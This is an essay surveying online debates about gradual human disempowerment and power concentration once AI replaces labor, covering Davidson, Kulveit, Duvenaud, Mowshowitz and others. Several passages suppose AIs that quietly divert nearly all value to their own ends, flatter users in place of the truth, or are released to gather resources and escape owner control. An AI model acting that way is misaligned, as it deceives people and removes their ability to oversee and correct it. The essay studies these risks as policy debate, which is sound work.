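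This account simplifies the timing, because Portuguese traders were already bringing enslaved Africans to Europe in the 1440s, half a century before Columbus. But plantations did greatly expand the trade, and religious justifications went along with it. A larger weakness of the comparison is that slaveholders had a strong interest in other people's work, and labor-replacing AI would remove that interest. Elites might save a thousandth of their income by abandoning people, which is a much weaker reason to change their morals.

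Elites could also do harm while remaining altruistic. The commenter who imagined a UBI that buys less each year added that well-meaning elites might offer unhappy people artificial pleasure, believing it would relieve their unhappiness. In this scenario, people absorbed in the pleasure would cost less to support, and life would get more expensive for those who refused it.

One dissenting commenter argued that power distorts what rulers know, because subordinates tell them what they want to hear, rather than corrupting their values. On this view, AI that served its owner honestly would correct the distortion, so a seizure of power might turn out less badly than people fear. This may be true of some rulers, but better information would hardly have changed the mind of Oman's Sultan Said, who feared educated subjects.

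Even if every step of the altruism argument holds, it shows only that people would survive. One participant in the power concentration thread found all four steps plausible and didn't expect everyone to die, but thought it more likely that Earth would become a nature reserve for humans than that the stars would be shared fairly. People in such a reserve might live well, but they couldn't remove whoever ran it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that once people had no labor to withdraw, politics alone would set everyone's income, and a government could halve the UBI of people it considered insufficiently MAGA or insufficiently woke.

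In a separate LessWrong exchange, one commenter argued that the values of whoever holds power matter more than how evenly power is spread, on the grounds that the decades of American dominance after 1990 were unusually peaceful. The other cited the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as counterexamples, and argued that because values can always drift, people can only make sure a powerful actor stays kind if they have enough power themselves to influence it.

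### Why kings gave up power

Commenters disagreed about why rulers have given up power in the past. One commenter, who recounted the fates of Charles I and Louis XVI, gave fear of revolution as the first reason and persuasion as the second. The commenter argued that persuasion worked because most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and kings and nobles read them. Louis XVI's court would probably have preferred a writer as witty as Voltaire who flattered the aristocracy, but there wasn't one. The commenter also thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right.

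Another commenter thought the role of kings had changed. Medieval kings depended on their lords, who tolerated them because the royal court settled disputes without much bloodshed. That reason for having a king disappeared as kings gained real power. On this account, powerful people restrain one another for their own benefit, and commoners gain only when one side needs them.

If elites made past concessions mainly out of fear, those concessions give little reason to expect them to share out of goodwill once machine soldiers remove that fear. Some rulers also made concessions because they needed money. Charles I recalled Parliament in 1640 because he could not pay for a war with the Scots, and Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General in 1789 because the crown was nearly bankrupt. Elites living off AI would be unlikely to run short of money.

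Persuasion is more encouraging, since it can work on rulers who need nothing from the people persuading them. But Voltaire had an audience at court partly because wit was scarce, and AI could supply elites with as much flattering wit as they wanted. The commenter, who was worried about AIs that argue for handing power to AIs, still had some hope. If making writing as engaging as possible takes few resources, a side with 1 percent of the budget could match one with 99 percent, and readers would choose between them on other grounds. Elites would choose partly by whether they wanted to hear that they should share power.

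## Would aligned AI protect people who do not work?

Some critics put more trust in AI itself than in elections or goodwill, which both leave the decision with people. If AI is aligned, meaning that it does what it is meant to do, they doubt that humanity could gradually lose power by accident, because somebody's AI would detect the problem and help to stop it. Much depends on whether the AI is meant to serve its owner, its user, or people in general, including those who neither own it nor pay for it. These critics mostly have owners and users in mind.

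### Davidson's case

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's economic influence would shrink once wages disappear. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the Alignment Forum post that proposed compulsory investment, Tom Davidson replies that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have superhuman AI invest it for them.

Davidson considers how AIs might end up with the money instead. If AIs earn no wages, they have nothing to save. If they do earn wages, anyone can run more AIs by making more chips, so competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax away over half of it. He also doesn't see why competition would force anyone to let AIs own property, since an owner can leave an AI to make money unsupervised and keep the proceeds. A commenter objected that companies face competition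 too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest and build lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to get close.

He similarly argues that AIs may produce most culture, but people with money will decide what sells. Jan Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AIs producing the culture. The person standing in for Kulveit replied that those humans might be shareholders in a company competing to make the best clickbait.

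The argument about governments matters most. Davidson counts only dozens of people in control of the leading countries and AI companies. If alignment is solved, each of them can have a truthful, superintelligent AI adviser that warns them when they are about to lose control. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He suggests that, at worst, the leaders could sit in a bunker while their AIs compete, then control whatever the AIs won.

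He also expects people to have time to respond, because gradual disempowerment would be visible as it happened, whereas a coup may succeed before anyone can resist it. AI that is only somewhat misaligned might not stay that way for long, because millions of AIs working at more than 100 times human speed could be improving alignment.

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He guesses that a future where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He doesn't say how likely those larger risks are.

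### Davidson argues against himself

Davidson then tries to make the opposing case, first for AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AIs that return a little of the value they create and divert more than 99 percent to their own ends. People adopt ideologies that excuse this. Leaders can't agree to stop because there are hundreds of them, they don't expect to die, and they can't verify each other's promises. A country could trust a rival's AI only if its own AI inspected the rival's training data and code, but the rival won't allow that because it doesn't trust the inspecting AI either.

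He finds the story coherent but doubts that culture would change so much. Radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. A commenter answered that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch. The commenter added that, in the paper's scenario, the same would happen to almost everyone.

Davidson's other version assumes that alignment is solved but nobody offers honest AI. Customers prefer to hear that they are right. Companies drop truthful models that make them look bad, then deceive themselves about having done so, until even their owners have no truthful adviser. A minority who insist on the truth could invest well and keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be under 1 percent.

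He wrote that this was "more convincing than I expected", but he still didn't think the threat was large. AIs will have to be truthful wherever people can check their answers, and he thinks this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees will also have strong reasons to want truthful models, which companies could keep for internal use as well.

### What it costs to stay in charge

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in a comment on the LessWrong post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that the failure the paper describes was plausible if developers could align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. A reader complained that the comment was popular even though it offered few arguments and Greenblatt hadn't read the paper in detail. Greenblatt agreed and downvoted his own comment, but David Duvenaud, one of the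 paper's authors, defended it as an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

Duvenaud accepted that solving alignment might be enough, but he worried about what would have to be given up to avoid a race that nobody wants. He imagined small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, while the states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of losing out later. He wasn't certain whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

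Another participant proposed a simple model in which two teams of humans and AIs compete and only the more powerful one survives. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. Team B does the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would lose control.

A commenter who shared Greenblatt's view reworked the model. Suppose B's head start is random, anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's does and still leave the final decisions to B's humans, so B wins almost half the time. If alignment isn't solved, B might spend a month working on it, with a 50 percent chance of success. B then needs a head start of more than a month, which it has in two cases out of six, so the chance that it wins with its humans in charge is

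2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of an even chance, but the commenter thought a team would face this disadvantage only once, while the opponent seemed to think it would keep facing it. If each new generation of AI set off another such contest, B would have a 1 in 216 chance of getting through three of them, compared with 1 in 8 if staying in charge were no disadvantage.

One of Kulveit's co-authors argued to Davidson that safe AI may perform so much worse that competition stops people from using it, even when they know how to build it. The co-author added that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI takes over. Others would then feel pressure to accept the same terms, because they need power now to have any later. Davidson thought this scenario involved misalignment, since a leader could otherwise hand power to an AI that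 represented the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed and said the problem was that circumstances can force people to choose between the short term and the long term.

### How would a shareholder lose out?

Another commenter on the announcement asked for a story, plausible at every step, that ended with AIs settling the stars while the remaining humans starved. The commenter wanted to know how shareholders would have lost their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win by promising to stop building gold statues to AI gods while voters went hungry. One of the paper's authors had admitted to having very little sense of what their own stocks were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what happened in their companies. The commenter agreed but said that companies still mostly serve their shareholders.

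The same author thought that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the commenter's assumptions failed completely, and expected the assumption about AI rights to weaken first. If AIs can own property, some income no longer belongs to humans, and Davidson's argument about capital becomes much weaker. Others in the thread expected AIs to have few rights by default.

Duvenaud offered an analogy closer to the story the commenter wanted. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. The representatives can't always earn as much as humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go bankrupt paying rent.

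Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family's investments bring in ten times its rent. If that income grows by 50 percent a year while rent doubles, rent will take all of it after eight years. But the family would have to be investing badly, because it could have bought land and collected rent itself. An AI that bought land for the family would protect the family from rising rents, so the analogy works only if people's AIs are shut out of the best investments or the state takes what people own.

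The person standing in for Kulveit had raised the first possibility, that the law kept most people from investing in the leading AI companies. A commenter asked why this would help AIs, since the same rules would presumably exclude AIs too. The stand-in answered that AIs inside a successful company could copy themselves and quickly exploit their position. The commenter still didn't see why these AIs would outpace humans with the same access and their own AI advisers. Davidson thought the legal barriers would mainly concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest. He seems right, but that outcome is bad for anyone the law keeps from investing.

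### An AI that serves the office

Kulveit thinks much of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that alignment would prevent the failure. But people often mean only that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with AI like that, without a few humans ending up in control, but Davidson disagrees.

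Kulveit also rejected the idea that dozens of people would control states and companies. He argued that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution, and that institutions will have AIs aligned with their own interests. A government AI aligned with the state as a whole would leave humans to rubber-stamp its decisions. One aligned with the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expected officials and citizens to fight.

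Davidson asked why the people at the top wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. Duvenaud had described one way things could go wrong in the other thread. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI, and factions fight over its instructions, some wanting it to care about world peace and others about domestic interests. The AI ends up with muddled directives and focuses on the growth of one power structure, while everyone else is permanently marginalized. This answers Davidson better than the idea that leaders fail to notice, because no single person needs to have wanted that result.

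### Conservation of wisdom

Davidson's argument also depends on leaders wanting good advice. One commenter agreed that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers now. The commenter cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who calls this pattern "conservation of wisdom".

Byrnes means that an AI built to satisfy unwise people's preferences will not supply the wisdom they lack. He is partly optimistic, because he expects people to ask their AIs what will happen and, if the answer is bad, what to do about it. But he is also pessimistic, because people want to keep their beliefs, avoid trouble and not think too hard about certain subjects. An AI can follow those wishes faithfully while its user heads for disaster, so a person who ends up miserable or dead did not necessarily have a misaligned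 AI.

Developers could instead build AI that favors the preferences people would endorse after careful thought. But then the developers supply the wisdom, and they have to persuade unwise people to use the AI. Such an AI would also try to change its users, so the users would no longer be fully in control, and the developers would have to get it right the first time.

Another commenter, borrowing an argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought the damage might be limited because only people who ignored AI advice would lose influence. If just 1 percent of people listened properly, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but this would be a one-time loss. Someone replied that some problems require nearly everyone to cooperate. If half the decision makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues.

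A leader who does ask may not get a useful answer either. One participant imagined an AI that politely confirms that humanity is on a path to disempowerment and that only massive government reform would help. The AI then declines to explain how to destabilize the government, because that would be illegal and it is being watched by other AIs, and offers mental health advice instead.

### Mowshowitz's second phase

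Zvi Mowshowitz treats aligning AI and preventing catastrophic misuse as only the first phase. If people succeed, they still have to find a stable arrangement in which humans control the future even though AI is better than they are at almost everything. He argues that if everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user, anyone who stays involved in decisions loses to someone who doesn't. People, companies and governments therefore hand over more and more decisions, even if the AIs never disobey or misunderstand an instruction.

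The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He noted that an individual already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against him, but this rarely happens. He thought AIs in China and America were unlikely to collude, so he expected checks and balances to last.

Mowshowitz answered that the paper's argument doesn't depend on collusion. Humans lose because they can't coordinate to resist the pressure to hand over control, and competition among AIs increases that pressure. He also thought Cowen wrongly assumed that human owners would control every AI. He expected many people to set AIs free deliberately, because an AI that can gather resources and pursue a goal by itself will achieve more than one that waits for permission. A law against AIs owning assets would be hard to enforce, since an AI could get a human to hold them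 on its behalf.

Davidson's argument about ownership is a partial answer, since someone can stop supervising an AI without giving away its profits. That works for an AI told to enrich its owner, if the owner can still collect, but not for one that someone has released to pursue a goal of its own. How much of the economy such AIs would control is uncertain, and neither writer estimates it.

Mowshowitz and Davidson are closer on what to do after alignment. Mowshowitz thinks asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment could work, though he wouldn't make it his main plan. He is much less willing than Davidson to leave the problem until then, because releasing powerful AI to everyone could permanently remove options.

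### Some humans or most humans

Even if Davidson is right, people without capital may not be safe. In his argument, ownership protects what he calls "a small fraction of" humans, and he says the same forces point strongly toward economic power concentrating in few hands. His tenfold estimate compares everyone losing power with two other dangers. One of these is extreme power concentration, which people who live by their wages have most reason to fear.

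In the discussion under the paper's announcement, a commenter argued that keeping everyone alive would be cheap, since feeding humanity costs about 1 percent of world output. Someone replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would cost closer to 100 percent of today's output. The first commenter had claimed only that some humans could stay in control and cheaply keep the others alive, and added, "I don't think the typical person should find this reassuring".

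Another commenter on Davidson's post argued that fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while people remained economically indispensable. Someone agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. One exception is the Khmer Rouge, which depended on Cambodians' farm work but still caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population or more.

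Luke Drago objects that AI that does what its owners want makes the owners stronger, so solving alignment in this sense could speed up the intelligence curse. A machine aligned with a ruler would obey an order to fire on a crowd, which a human soldier might refuse. Critics have proposed aligning AI with people's interests generally. Such an AI might refuse to help a government abandon or repress its citizens. Drago doubts that firms would build it, because owners who pay for an AI will usually want one that puts them first.

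A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* announcement offered some evidence against him, noting that Anthropic was already trying to give its AI values. But a company that chooses an AI's values can later change them, and a less scrupulous competitor can sell obedient AI. Davidson suggested giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This might help people organize and notice when they were losing influence, but it would not give them anything to bargain with.

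Elites may have their own reasons to limit how obedient AI is. If Kulveit is right that officials would fight an AI loyal only to the president, those officials might insist on AI that refuses illegal orders from anyone, which would also benefit ordinary citizens. But they would be protecting themselves from one another, and if they all agreed to change a law, it would no longer give the AI any reason to refuse.
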